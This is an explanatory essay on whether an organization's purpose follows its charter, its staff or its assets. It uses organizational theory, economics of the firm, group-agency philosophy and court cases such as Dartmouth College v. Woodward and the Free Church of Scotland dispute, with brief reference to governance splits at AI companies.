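# Whether an Organization's Purpose Lives in Its Charter, Its People or Its Assets

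## What does it mean for an organization to have a purpose?

An organization's purpose is the end it exists to serve, such as curing a disease, teaching children or earning money for its owners. People need to ask where that purpose resides only when the founding documents, the staff and the property are no longer together. An organization may split in two, change its legal form or lose its founders, and then more than one party may claim to carry on the original mission. Courts, charities, research institutes and software projects have all faced this problem. AI companies now face it too, because some of their founders promised to put safety ahead of profit and may later leave the company.

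Suppose a laboratory of forty people develops vaccines for diseases of poor countries. After its director quarrels with the board of the corporation that owns it, thirty-seven of the forty leave, rent rooms across town and continue the same research under a new name. The owner keeps the building, the samples, the bank account, the old name and the founding document, with its sentence about vaccines for the poor. Each side writes to the donors claiming to be the laboratory. Which is right?

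The walkout separated three things. The charter is the set of founding legal documents that state the organization's purpose and set out who may make decisions for it and who may amend the documents. The people are the founders, leaders and staff, with the skills and shared aims they take with them when they leave. The assets are whatever stays with the legal owner. Here they were a building, samples, money and a name, and in an AI company they would also include computing power, data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system). Sociologists and economists have offered reasons why a purpose might follow any one of the three. Asking where the purpose lives combines several questions, and the two halves of a split organization often misunderstand each other because each is answering a different one.

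### Three tests

The plainest of these questions is who has the legal right to act for the organization. In the invented case, the owner's board does. It can sign contracts, spend the money in the account, hire new scientists and sue the departed staff if they keep using the old name. If the charter allows it, the board can also rewrite the sentence about vaccines for the poor. The thirty-seven can do none of this, no matter how long they worked there.

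Practical control over a decision often lies with someone other than the person who has the right to make it. Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) calls the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over decisions "real authority", and builds a theory of how organizations divide the two. Suppose that for ten years the board approved every research plan the director brought to it, because no board member could judge a vaccine trial. The director then ran the laboratory, whatever the charter provided. Or suppose that a single donor pays two thirds of the budget and has no seat on the board, yet no plan she dislikes goes ahead. After the walkout, her choice of where to send the next check may do more than the board or the director to determine which side prospers. While everyone agrees, an outside observer cannot tell whether the board could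 have refused the plans it approved. Splits are worth studying because disagreements are the best evidence of who has practical control.

Capacity is the ability to go on doing the work. In the invented laboratory, neither side has it the day after the walkout. The staff know how to make a vaccine but have no freezers, and the owner has freezers but nobody who knows how to use them. Each can try to replace what it lost, the owner by hiring and the staff by raising money, so which side has capacity depends on how much time has passed and on what was scarce. The owner has the advantage if the samples took twenty years to collect, and the staff have it if the knowledge exists only in the memory and habits of a team that has worked together for years.

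So the owner has legal authority, a donor may have practical control, and either side could end up with the capacity. Beyond that, there may be no fact about which side is "really" the laboratory, though a court may still have to award the name and the money to somebody. The three tests apply to every case that follows, including the founding of Anthropic in 2021 by former employees of OpenAI, which accounts for much of the current interest in the subject.

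### Stated and operative purpose

A side can pass all three tests and still abandon the purpose. The owner of the hypothetical laboratory might hire an excellent new team and set it to work on a profitable skin cream while the charter still contains the sentence about vaccines. Describing this case requires distinguishing the stated purpose, which the founders and their successors wrote down, from the operative purpose, which is evident in the organization's decisions and spending.

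The American sociologist Charles Perrow distinguished "official" from "operative" goals in a 1961 paper on goals in complex organizations. Kerr (1995), in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, an update of a 1975 article, quotes Perrow's description of official goals as "purposely vague and general" and explains why they tend to be so. Nearly everyone can accept a statement like "All Americans are entitled to health care." An operative goal for health care has to specify where the money will come from and which other aims will go unfunded, so people start to object. Vagueness helps an organization win support, but it causes trouble after a split, because two groups with quite different plans can both cite the same sentence.

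Perrow's study of a general hospital, first published in 1963, shows how much an organization's official purpose can differ from the one it pursues. He summarized it in *Organizations*, a 1968 encyclopedia entry by Blau, Perrow and colleagues. As technology and patients' demands changed, control of the hospital passed from its trustees to its doctors and then to administrators. The official statements of the hospital's purpose changed only gradually, but its effective policies changed sharply several times. The hospital shifted its focus from poor Jewish patients to middle-class patients, both Jewish and gentile. Research became more important relative to teaching. The managers started programs that competed with non-Jewish hospitals, which their predecessors had avoided doing. These changes happened without a walkout or a rival claimant.

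An outsider can find an organization's operative purpose by Kerr's method, which is to look at what the organization rewards and punishes. Universities hope for good teaching, but they promote professors almost entirely for research and publication, so professors sensibly spend their time on research. Kerr also describes a claims department at an insurance company whose managers wanted accurate work. Outstanding employees received a raise of 5 percent, those above average 4 percent, and those guilty of gross negligence 3 percent. Anyone absent or late three times in six months lost the whole raise, and the company got good attendance. An outsider would have learned more about the department's purpose from its pay rules than from any statement by its managers.

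Rewards are still imperfect evidence of an organization's purpose. Kerr allows that a gap between what leaders hope for and what they reward can be an oversight, or can mean that the leaders are getting exactly what they want and would rather not say so. He also grants that some employees do a job well with no reward for it, and calls the employer in such cases "only a fortunate bystander". This matters when an organization splits, because a purpose that rests on the staff's private convictions, with no support in the pay or promotion rules, can leave with them, and those who stay may take some time to notice.

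A gap between an organization's official rules and its conduct is not in itself a betrayal of its purpose. Peter Blau, in his part of the encyclopedia entry on theories of organization, points out that conduct never matches the official blueprint perfectly, if only because some of the official rules conflict with one another. The size of the gap matters, and so does whether it is growing or shrinking.

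The same purpose can be described broadly or narrowly. Perrow's example is the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, an American charity that worked only on polio and then turned to a variety of diseases. The sociologist David Sills took this to be a change of goal. But one could equally say that the goal had always been research on disease, or keeping the organization going, or even preserving the positions of its top executives, and that only the means had changed. In Perrow's view the evidence cannot settle the matter by itself, since any end can serve as a means to some further end, and what a researcher labels a goal depends largely on the purpose of the study. When an organization splits, each side can also choose how to describe its purpose, and has a stronger motive than a researcher to choose the description that suits it. The departed staff of the invented laboratory will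 describe its purpose as vaccines for the poor, while the owner, now making skin cream, will describe it as medical research. The charter's wording limits how far each side can go, which gives founders a reason to write it narrowly, although a narrow purpose can be achieved or become obsolete.

Two other groups in Perrow's survey show that an organization's survival can conflict with keeping its purpose. The Townsend organization campaigned for the interests of older Americans. As it declined, its leaders let it turn from politics to recreation, which kept the members together. The Woman's Christian Temperance Union, which had campaigned against alcohol, could have returned to broader welfare work after Prohibition collapsed. It kept to its cause instead and, when Perrow wrote, appeared to be dying as a result. Judging the two only by survival would favor the Townsend leaders, even though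 only the Union kept its purpose.

### The legal forms

How firmly a stated purpose binds anyone depends on the organization's legal form, and above all on who can sue when its managers ignore the purpose. The forms below are American because most of the AI companies in question are.

A corporation is an organization that the law treats as a person. It owns property and makes contracts in its own name, and it continues to exist when its members change. In a business corporation, shareholders elect directors, who oversee the managers. In Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, the usual rule is that directors may weigh the interests of workers or the public only so far as doing so benefits the shareholders financially, according to the law firm Cooley's note *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026).

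A nonprofit may earn money, run a large business and pay its managers well, but it has no shareholders and may not distribute its profits to owners. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann argued in 1980 that this rule reassures customers who cannot judge what they are buying, such as a patient who arrives at a hospital in an emergency. The law review essay *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* starts from Hansmann's theory but adds that the rule has a drawback, because if shareholders normally monitor managers, a nonprofit has to find someone else to do it.

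A charitable trust is property that trustees hold for a public purpose and may not treat as their own. A private trust, say for a family's children, has beneficiaries who can sue a dishonest trustee. A charitable trust generally has no such beneficiaries because it serves the public at large. English common law therefore let the attorney general, the Crown's senior lawyer, act for the public, and American states adopted this arrangement. This account comes from a draft restatement of charity law excerpted in The ALI Adviser, an American Law Institute publication. The draft applies the attorney general's authority to every charity, whether a trust or a nonprofit corporation. State laws differ in detail, but according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *State Attorneys General Powers and Responsibilities* (2021), they consistently let the attorney general protect assets that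 donors or founders dedicated to charity.

An attorney general can investigate, demand documents and ask a court to act. According to the association's *Charities Regulation 101*, most can pursue directors who violate their duties and can seek to dissolve the organization. But they do not run the charity, and they may not substitute their own judgment for the trustees' on matters the law leaves to the trustees. All these remedies apply to property and to the conduct of those who manage it. An attorney general could stop the owner of the invented laboratory, if it is a charity, from spending vaccine money on skin cream, but could not make the thirty-seven scientists come back.

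A public benefit corporation falls between a business and a charity. It can pay its shareholders, but its certificate of incorporation must name at least one public benefit. Its directors must balance that benefit against the shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people affected by its conduct. Delaware created the form in 2013 and made it easier to adopt and to abandon in 2020, as Cooley notes. The state removed the special majority vote required for a change of status and the right of dissenting shareholders to have a court value their shares.

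Few people can enforce the directors' duty to balance. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, directors owe no duty to the people whom the public benefit would reach. A balancing decision satisfies their duties if they were informed, had no conflict of interest and did not choose something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Only shareholders who together own at least 2 percent of the stock can sue over the balance. In a company listed on a stock exchange, the threshold is stock worth $2 million if that is less. For an unlisted company worth $100 billion, 2 percent is about $2 billion. The company must report on its public benefit at least every two years, but only to its shareholders unless its own rules require wider reporting.

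Founders can also combine the forms. A nonprofit can own shares in a PBC, as the OpenAI Foundation does in OpenAI's for-profit company, and each organization is then subject to its own rules. Suppose the invented laboratory is a charity and sets up a PBC to sell its vaccine. The attorney general can question what the charity does with its shares, but only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue the company's directors over how they balance profit against public benefit. The charity is probably the only shareholder with both a large enough stake and a reason to sue on behalf of the poor. Whether anyone enforces the company's stated purpose then depends on the charity's directors, who would have to sue a board they may have chosen themselves.

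## Why might a purpose follow the charter, the people or the assets?

An organization's legal form determines who may sue over its purpose, but does not explain why its work keeps to that purpose over time or stops doing so. Psychologists have looked for the explanation in the staff, economists in the property and philosophers in the rules for making decisions.

### The people

Benjamin Schneider, an American organizational psychologist, made the classic case for the people in a 1987 article called "The People Make the Place". He argued that "the attributes of people ... are the fundamental determinants of organizational behavior" (quoted in Jackson and Chung, 2008, *The People Make the Place Complicated*).

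Schneider described a cycle with three steps. In attraction, people seek out organizations whose members seem to be like themselves. In selection, members choose recruits who resemble them. In attrition, those who don't fit leave. Each round makes the staff more alike, and eventually the organization does whatever people of that kind tend to do. For example, a laboratory that makes vaccines for poor countries will attract applicants willing to turn down a drug company's salary, its director will prefer the ones who ask about malaria, and a recruit who hoped for patents will leave within two years. Schneider traced the start of the cycle to the founder, whose aims determine what the organization first does and therefore whom it first attracts. On this account, when thirty-seven of forty scientists move across town, the purpose moves with them.

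Schneider thought the cycle sorted people by personality and interests, but Jackson and Chung point out that people also accept or avoid one another because of age, ethnicity, education and occupation. They imagine a study in which business units with more varied personalities are less cohesive. The cause might be that those units mix several occupations, whose members quarrel over money and status. So staff can be very alike without sharing an aim. For example, forty virologists who trained at the same two universities may get on well and still disagree about whether poor countries should come first.

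A more serious objection is that the cycle works for whoever controls hiring. If the owner appoints a director who prefers skin cream, the same three steps will gradually produce a staff who like making skin cream. Schneider's theory explains how a staff comes to share a purpose, but it includes no way for them to defend that purpose against a new boss except by leaving.

Researchers at Stanford and MIT collected evidence on what happens when the boss changes through the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies, which followed young technology firms in Silicon Valley in the 1990s. *Labor Pains* (Baron, Hannan and Burton, 2001) covers 173 firms, 101 of which supplied usable figures on staff turnover. The firms made computers, software, telecommunications equipment, medical technology or semiconductors, and the typical firm was six years old at the first visit. The researchers asked each founder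 whether they had started with an organizational model in mind, and asked the current chief executive about the present one. They coded the answers on three dimensions: what would keep employees at the firm, how managers would choose them, and how managers would coordinate their work.

Most answers fell into a few combinations. Founders with a "commitment" model hired for cultural fit and hoped the firm would feel like a family. Those with a "star" model hired brilliant people for their long-term potential and gave them autonomy, while those with an "autocracy" model paid people to do closely supervised work. Founders often brought their model from an earlier setting. The star model resembles academic science, and 42.3 percent of the medical technology and research firms began with it, compared with 1.6 percent of the others.

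Among firms whose founder was still chief executive, 64.3 percent had kept the original model on all three dimensions, compared with 23.6 percent of firms where someone else had taken over. Firms that changed the model had higher turnover, even after the researchers allowed for changes of chief executive, and higher turnover in turn slowed revenue growth. The departures appeared to be concentrated among the longest-serving employees, a pattern the researchers call "old guard disenchantment", rather than among the newest recruits, who the researchers thought might leave because they had joined on an outdated reputation. Michael Hannan, one of the three researchers, later said that moving a growing firm from a star or commitment model to a bureaucratic one "proves to be dangerous", according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2007). Investors sometimes pressed for that kind of change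 when money was short.

These results partly support Schneider, since the people most attached to the founder's arrangements are the most likely to leave when a successor changes them. But part of what a founder sets up can outlast the founder's model. Baron and colleagues report that the founder's model predicted how many managers and administrators a firm had years later, while the current chief executive's model did not. *The Road Taken* (Baron, Burton and Hannan, 1996), an earlier analysis of 100 of the firms, also traced the influence of founders' models on later personnel practice.

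The researchers acknowledge the limits of their evidence and call their findings suggestive. Founders were recalling their intentions years later, and nobody could date the changes of model exactly, so some firms may have changed because staff were already leaving. The models also describe how a firm treats its employees rather than its purpose, so a company could switch from star to bureaucracy and go on making the same heart valve.

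### The assets

In *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (1990), the economists Oliver Hart and John Moore identify a firm with the assets its owners control, and reduce the owner's rights to one, the right to exclude others from using an asset. The owner of a machine decides who may work on it, and the owner of a client list decides who may see it. But human capital "cannot be bought or sold", as Moore put it in *The Firm as a Collection of Assets* (1991), so people influence one another by controlling physical capital.

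Control over things becomes control over people because skills often need particular equipment. Hart and Moore illustrate this with a luxury yacht, a chef, a skipper and a tycoon who is the only possible customer. Gourmet meals at sea are worth 240 to the tycoon, but the chef must first spend 100 learning a cuisine that is useless anywhere else. The parties cannot fix in advance by contract how they will divide the gains, so they will have to bargain later. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef needs the agreement of both the skipper and the tycoon, expects a third of the 240, or 80, and does not learn the cuisine. If the tycoon owns it, the skipper is replaceable, so the chef bargains with the tycoon alone, expects 120 and learns the cuisine. Ownership of the yacht changes what the chef learns without anyone giving an order. On this argument, staff acquire over the years the skills and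 habits that suit whoever can deny them access to the assets they work with.

A numerical example applies the same reasoning to a walkout. Suppose a team designs vaccines on a computing cluster that someone else owns. Together, the team and the cluster produce 100 a year. The team alone would produce 20, and the cluster with newly hired staff would produce 40. Apart, they would produce 60, so cooperation adds a surplus of 40. If the team and the owner split the surplus equally, the team gets 20 + 20 = 40 and the owner gets 40 + 20 = 60.

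Hart and Moore use a more general rule, the Shapley value, which gives each party its average contribution over all the orders in which the parties could join. If the team joins first, it contributes 20. If it joins second, it raises the total from 40 to 100 and contributes 60. Its average is 40, the same as before. The owner gets the larger share because the cluster alone is worth more than the team alone.

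Now a rival with its own cluster offers the team 90, as Microsoft offered to take on OpenAI's staff in 2023. The owner can get 40 with new staff, so it will pay the team at most 60 of the 100 they produce together, and the team leaves. Separately, the owner and the team get 130 in total. Hart and Moore's assumptions allow for this, since a group whose parts are worth more separately can always divide.

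The members' attachment to the purpose could change the outcome. Suppose the rival would put the team to work on something other than vaccines. If the members would give up at least 30 a year to continue with vaccines, the owner can keep them by paying its maximum of 60. If the rival also makes vaccines, their attachment gives the owner no advantage.

The number of people who leave also matters. Hart and Moore call a set of skilled people a "key group" if an asset adds nothing to the return on anyone's training unless more than half of the group is present. An owner can survive losing a few members of such a group, but not thirty-seven out of forty.

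An enforceable charter would change these numbers. In Hart and Moore's theory, the owner decides how to use an asset except where an earlier contract has specified the use. A charter that a court will enforce can serve as such a contract. Suppose the owner could earn its 40 only by switching the cluster to cosmetics, and that new staff working on vaccines would produce 25. A clause reserving the cluster for vaccines then lowers the owner's outside option to 25. Before the rival appears, the surplus is now 100 − 20 − 25 = 55, and the team's share rises from 40 to 47.5. After the rival appears, the outside options add up to 115, more than the 100 that the team and the cluster produce together, so the team still leaves. The cluster will go on making vaccines, but at a quarter of the former output.

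A clause about access would protect the purpose better. If the charter also entitles the team to use the cluster for vaccines over the owner's objections, the team can have the whole 100 without bargaining, which is more than the rival's 90. But the owner would gain 25 from an empty cluster, so it could pay the team 15 to leave for the rival. The team would then have 105 and the owner 10, and both would be better off than if the team had stayed. This right therefore protects the purpose only if the charter also forbids the team to sell it.

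Shareholders can lose the people who make a company valuable. In 1994 American fund managers holding 30 percent of the shares in Saatchi & Saatchi, a British advertising group, opposed a generous option package for its chairman, Maurice Saatchi. He left, several key executives followed, and with his brother Charles they set up a rival agency that soon took many important accounts. One of the executives complained on resigning that the company had left him. In the view of the economists Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales, whose work is described in Chicago Booth's *The Governance of the New Enterprise*, the fund managers had treated the agency as a traditional company defined by its assets, when its most valuable resources were its people and their relationships with clients.

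In *Power in a Theory of the Firm*, Rajan and Zingales (1998) argue that regulating access to critical resources can give people better incentives than ownership does. Chicago Booth's example is a brokerage that passes leads on new clients to a junior broker. A broker who neglects the leads loses them to a colleague, but one who turns them into lasting relationships becomes valuable and could take the clients elsewhere. That broker stays because of the rest of the firm, such as an analyst who shares tips or someone in another department who answers quickly. One person who leaves loses those ties, though a whole team can leave and keep them. Hart and Moore suspect that their argument extends to intangible assets such as goodwill, and they doubt that anyone can explain authority in a firm without some nonhuman asset. The value of people relative to equipment varies by field, and economists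 have measured it for scientists and their buildings.

Holmström (1998), in *The Firm as a Subeconomy*, raised a different objection. Taken literally, the Hart and Moore model can explain why individuals own assets but not why firms do. The yacht in Hart and Moore's example belongs to a tycoon with tastes of his own, but a computing cluster usually belongs to a corporation. Saying that the purpose follows the assets to their owner therefore doesn't help much until we know how a corporation comes to have a purpose.

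### The charter

The American philosopher Peter French proposed an answer in 1979 and developed it in his 1984 book *Collective and Corporate Responsibility*. He argued that every corporation has an internal decision structure, made up of a chart of posts and levels and a set of rules for recognizing when a decision counts as the corporation's own. An executive may support a plan to please a superior or win a promotion, but once the plan has passed through the structure and fits established policy, the corporation has adopted it for its own reasons. French concluded that corporations can have intentions and bear moral responsibility. Critics replied that real decisions seldom follow the chart, which is again the gap between formal and real authority.

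In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit (2003) offers an argument that does not depend on the chart. He imagines an employee-owned company whose workers must decide whether to give up a pay raise to buy protection against electrocution. They agree that they should if the danger is serious, the measure would work and the loss of pay is bearable. Three workers judge the matter as follows.

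| Question | Worker A | Worker B | Worker C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the danger serious? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Would the measure work? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is the loss of pay bearable? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Should we give up the raise? | No | No | No | No |

If the group votes only on the last question, it keeps the raise. If a chairperson takes a vote on each of the first three questions and deduces the answer to the last from the results, the group gives up the raise, although every member opposes giving it up. Each worker reasons correctly in both cases, so the result depends on the procedure.

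The problem does not arise only from unlucky votes. Pettit and the philosopher Christian List proved in 2002 that no voting rule can meet four conditions at once on logically connected questions. As Moen (2021) sets them out in *Eliminating Group Agency*, the rule must accept any consistent views that members hold, produce a complete and consistent set of group views, give members equal weight, and settle each question only by members' views on that question, in the same way for every question. List and Pettit think a group should give up the last condition and let its answer to one question follow from its answers to others. Requiring very large majorities would also prevent contradictions, but it would often leave the group with no view. In *Group agency*, List and Pettit (2011) conclude that some groups really are agents over and above their members, and that this involves nothing mysterious.

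The dilemma matters most for an organization's purpose when it unfolds over time. Pettit describes a political party that votes in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defense. In September its members consider more spending in other areas. A majority may favor that too, even though each member's views are consistent, and the party would then have made promises it cannot keep together. To remain credible, it must usually let the earlier votes settle the later one. Pettit includes associations whose executives must justify their actions by a charter among the groups that face this choice. A charter can thus supply a lasting premise for later decisions. If it says that the laboratory exists to make vaccines for the poor, and the directors accept that cosmetics do not serve the poor, then they must reject cosmetics, even if they would all personally prefer to make them.

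Moen objects that members can foresee the result of a procedure and vote to get the one they want. Worker A believes that the danger is serious but wants the raise. By voting that the danger is not serious, A changes the majority on that question, and the group keeps the raise. The members' preferences have then determined the result, and the record contains a judgment that the majority does not believe. Moen adds that no decision procedure can guarantee sincere voting, and that List and Pettit seem to concede that their remedies cannot be relied on. A board that wants to sell cosmetics can find, by a proper vote, that good skin care is a health need of the poor, in which case the charter affects only how the decision is worded.

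Pettit expects a group that keeps reversing itself to lose its hold on its members and the respect of outsiders, so past commitments bind a group only weakly when nobody compares its new decisions with its earlier ones. He also grants that a group cannot exist without members. After a complete change of staff, the same procedure will draw on different people's judgments, and they may honestly read the original statement of purpose in a new way.

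### Goal displacement

All three explanations assume that the organization still has its purpose when it splits. Sociologists have long described organizations whose purpose had faded even though their documents, staff and property were still in place. They call this goal displacement, in which an organization's means replace its ends.

In *Political Parties* (1911), the German-born sociologist Robert Michels described how an organization can drift from its purpose, drawing chiefly on the history of the German Social Democratic Party. The party's program called for an end to capitalism, and its members built a large apparatus to pursue that end, with a treasury, newspapers and paid officials. Many officials had been manual workers, and their salaries and standing now depended on the party's continued existence. The members also came to depend on the officials' expertise and rarely replaced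 them. A serious confrontation with the state might have brought the program closer, but it would also have put the apparatus at risk. Michels argued that the leaders grew cautious for that reason, even though the party still had its revolutionary program, its experienced socialists and more money than ever.

The American sociologist Philip Selznick described a similar result with a different cause in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949). Congress had created the Tennessee Valley Authority in 1933 to build dams, control floods and develop a poor region. To win local support, its leaders ran the farm program through the region's agricultural colleges, which had their closest ties to better-off farmers. Selznick called this co-optation, which means bringing outside groups into an organization's decisions to head off their opposition. The Authority's agricultural staff came to defend the colleges'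 interests, even against other federal agencies that were trying to help poorer farmers. The Authority also retreated from its policy of keeping a strip of public land around its reservoirs. Both changes happened without Congress rewriting the purposes in the founding statute.

Whether these cases count as a loss of purpose depends partly on how one describes the purpose, as with Perrow's polio charity. The Authority did build its dams, and a Social Democrat could say that a strong party was the only road to socialism. Even so, Michels and Selznick complicate the comparison between the two sides of a split, because the side that stays may have already lost its purpose even if it keeps the charter, most of the staff and all the equipment. The side that leaves usually starts with few assets to protect, so its early loyalty to the purpose is weak evidence of what it will do once it has its own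 payroll and buildings.

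## How have courts decided which side of a split keeps the property?

Judges have tended to decide these disputes by asking narrow questions that evidence can settle, such as whom the charter put in charge, which side still holds the founders' principles, what the organization's highest body decided, or whose name is on the deed. They cannot wait twenty years to see which side stays loyal to the purpose. The same building can go to different people depending on which question the judge asks. Most of the leading cases concern churches and one concerns a college, since such bodies often hold property that donors gave for a stated purpose.

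### The charter as a contract

In 1769 King George III chartered Dartmouth College in New Hampshire under twelve trustees, who would choose their own successors. The founder and first president, the preacher Eleazar Wheelock, had the right to name the next president in his will, and he named his son John. The trustees removed John in 1815 after a long quarrel, and his efforts to return drew in the state legislature. *What Was the Dartmouth College Case Really About* (O'Kelley, 2021) reconstructs the struggle that followed.

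The new governor, William Plumer, cared less about Wheelock than about the principle that colleges were public institutions. He thought a board that appointed its own members belonged in a monarchy, and argued that the college existed "for the public good, not for the benefit or emolument of its trustees". In June 1816 the legislature renamed the corporation Dartmouth University, enlarged the board from twelve to twenty-one, and let the governor choose the nine new members. It also created a board of twenty-five overseers who could veto major decisions.

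Nine of the old trustees refused to cooperate. When Plumer came to Hanover in August for the new board's first meeting, the usual meeting place was locked. The board met elsewhere but was two members short of a quorum. In December the legislature lowered the quorum and imposed penalties on anyone who acted as a trustee, officer or professor under the old charter.

From March 1817 two rival institutions taught in the same small town. The University had seized the buildings and the main library. The college's treasurer and secretary, William Woodward, had also joined the University, taking the original charter, the seal and the records, including the titles to the college's property. John Wheelock gave the University seven valuable properties and left it about twice as much again when he died that April. He arranged for title to the seven properties to return to his estate if the 1816 law was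 overturned without the consent of the University's trustees.

The College had four of the six teachers, including its president, Francis Brown, and almost all the students, but hardly any property. Teachers and students met in rooms around Hanover and used the students' own libraries, which held nearly as many books as the one the College had lost. The University had the property, but it attracted two students at first and never more than about ten.

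The old trustees sued Woodward for the seal, the records and the account books. These were minor items, but the parties agreed to frame the case so that the winner would control the whole school. New Hampshire's highest court ruled for Woodward, and the trustees appealed.

Chief Justice John Marshall's opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819) began with the college's founding. Its promoters had told the Crown that donors would make large contributions once a corporation existed to receive them. The Crown granted the charter, and "on its faith the property is conveyed". Marshall held that this exchange was a contract. The US Constitution forbids states to impair contracts, and New Hampshire had taken over the Crown's obligations at independence. Marshall found that the 1816 law had altered the bargain because, in a line quoted in Milestone Documents' *Trustees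 of Dartmouth College v. Woodward*, "The will of the State is substituted for the will of the donors". The old trustees had their buildings back that spring.

Under Marshall's reasoning, the old trustees would have recovered the buildings even if every student had gone to the University. The staff did matter, because they kept the College operating through two years of litigation. Brown turned down a better-paid presidency elsewhere to stay.

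The rule protects the people whom a charter puts in charge, and protects the purpose only if those people keep to it. The Dartmouth trustees had dismissed the man the founder chose to succeed him, and nothing in the ruling barred them from doing so. The rule also doesn't help a public that has good reason to reform a bad board, as Plumer complained. Many states responded by reserving a general right to amend the charters they granted, and courts accepted this. If the invented vaccine laboratory from earlier sections had a charter like Dartmouth's, its owner could resist a state takeover, but the charter wouldn't help the thirty-seven scientists who left.

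### Fidelity to the founders

In 1843 a third of the ministers of the Church of Scotland, the official state church, left to form the Free Church of Scotland, chiefly because landowners could impose ministers on congregations. They raised money for new churches and built a parallel organization (Getzler, 2013, *Faith, Trust, and Charity*). They still believed that the state should support a national church, a doctrine known as the Establishment Principle. Thomas Chalmers, who presided over their first General Assembly, told it that they were leaving a corrupted establishment but "would rejoice in returning to a pure one".

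Support for that principle faded over the following decades. In 1900 the General Assembly voted to unite with the United Presbyterian Church, which had always opposed state support for religion. The vote was 643 to 27, according to The Spectator's *The Decision Against the United Free Church of Scotland* (1904). The dissenters included about twenty-four ministers, most from the Highlands. They argued that they alone were now the Free Church and claimed all its property, worth well over a million pounds even without the church buildings.

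Cranmer's *Christian Doctrine and Judicial Review* traces the claim through the courts. The minority argued that donors had given the money in trust for particular doctrines. They said the united church had dropped the Establishment Principle and no longer held in full to the Westminster Confession, a seventeenth-century statement of Calvinist belief that includes predestination. Two Scottish courts ruled against them. The House of Lords, then the highest court for Scottish civil cases, heard the appeal twice because a judge died before it was decided. In August 1904 it ruled for the minority by five to two, and about thirty congregations won the property of the whole Church.

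Lord Halsbury, the Lord Chancellor, said that judges had only to find the original purpose of the trust, not decide whether a doctrine was sound. People could change their beliefs as they liked, but if earlier members had left money for a purpose, their successors "have no right to change the object endowed". He gave great weight to Chalmers's address because the Church had circulated it to attract supporters. He thought the two churches had never come to share a belief about the state and had merely agreed to say nothing about their differences.

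The unionists pointed out that they had followed the Barrier Act, a church law of 1697 that requires most presbyteries, the regional councils of ministers and elders, to consent to changes to the rules. Lord Davey answered that the law regulated how the Assembly used its existing powers and gave it no new ones.

The two dissenting judges thought that a church could change its doctrine. Lord Macnaghten asked whether the Free Church had been incapable of growth from birth, "a dead branch and not a living Church". It had claimed to inherit the spiritual independence of the old Church of Scotland, and he could not conceive of an independent national church that lacked the power to revise the statement of belief its ministers had to sign. He ridiculed treating Chalmers's sermon as a prospectus for investors. Lord Lindley relied on the Church's model trust deed, which the Assembly adopted in 1851.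 The deed placed the trustees of church property under the Assembly's direction and mentioned possible union with other Christian bodies. Lord Alverstone, in the majority, replied that a power to unite did not include a power to hand the funds to a body that rejected the Church's fundamental principles.

Lindley's argument is the harder one to answer, because it accepts that the donors' intentions govern. Donors who gave under the model deed could see that the Assembly would direct the trustees and might lead the Church into a union. Most of them had died, and the evidence did not settle whether they had entrusted their money to a set of doctrines or to an assembly that would go on interpreting doctrine. In *Sanders v. Baggerly* (1910), judges of the Arkansas Supreme Court began from the opposite presumption, that every church has an implied power to unite with others.

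Critics of the 1904 rule usually complain that it freezes an organization's purpose. The Spectator accepted the decision as good law but compared it to a heavy fine on a church "for presuming to think". It added that even if most of the dissenters compromised, two or three who held out could still claim the funds. It proposed a remedy that Halsbury had himself indicated, a clause in the constitution allowing the Assembly to alter its creed. But such a clause gives donors little protection, because the governing body can rewrite the purpose whenever it likes. Founders therefore have to choose between a purpose that may become obsolete and one that their successors can discard.

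The rule also gives small groups a reason to accuse one another of betrayal. In 2000 the Free Church itself split when twenty-two ministers left and formed the Free Church of Scotland (Continuing). By 2005 the two bodies were in court, each claiming to be the true Free Church, according to the case summary *Bannatyne v Overtoun*. One accused the other of abandoning the right of "continued protest", which it considered a fundamental principle.

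### Parliament steps in

The minority that won owned far more property than it could use. The legal historian F. W. Maitland, quoted by Getzler, wrote that the dead hand had come down "with a resounding slap upon the living body of the Church". The judges had rejected a suggestion that they divide the assets, so only Parliament could change the result. The Spectator thought that a law overturning the highest court's decision on ownership would set a very dangerous precedent, but Parliament reallocated the property a year after the judgment.

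The preamble to the UK Parliament's *Churches (Scotland) Act, 1905* (1905) cites a royal commission's finding that the Free Church was "unable adequately to carry out all the trusts of the property". Under the Act, five commissioners were to divide the property as they thought fair and equitable, and no court could review their orders. Local church property would normally go to the Free Church if its supporters made up at least a third of the eligible members, meaning people who had belonged to the congregation just before the union, still lived in the district and now belonged to one of the two rival congregations. Free Church supporters could therefore keep a building even if twice as many eligible members had joined the union.

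The commissioners had to give the Free Church enough from the central funds to train and support its ministers, care for aged ministers, widows and orphans, and run its administration. If money already set aside for a special purpose, such as a mission, went to the united church, it had to be used for the same or a similar purpose as far as possible. Each church would then hold its share under its own constitution.

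Parliament overrode legal title because of a large shortfall in capacity, without disputing the Lords' finding about which side had kept the founders' doctrines. An ordinary claimant cannot count on this remedy, since few property disputes lead to an act of Parliament.

### Deference to the governing body

American judges had foreseen the difficulty a generation earlier. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Watson v. Jones* (1871) arose from the Walnut Street Presbyterian Church in Louisville, Kentucky, whose members divided over slavery at the time of the Civil War. Two of its three elders, Watson and Galt, belonged to the proslavery side and kept rehiring a minister most members did not want. The Synod of Kentucky, a higher council of the church, sent a committee to hold an election for more elders. Watson and Galt refused to open the building, so the majority elected three new elders on the sidewalk.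 A court marshal took charge of the church during the years of litigation that followed.

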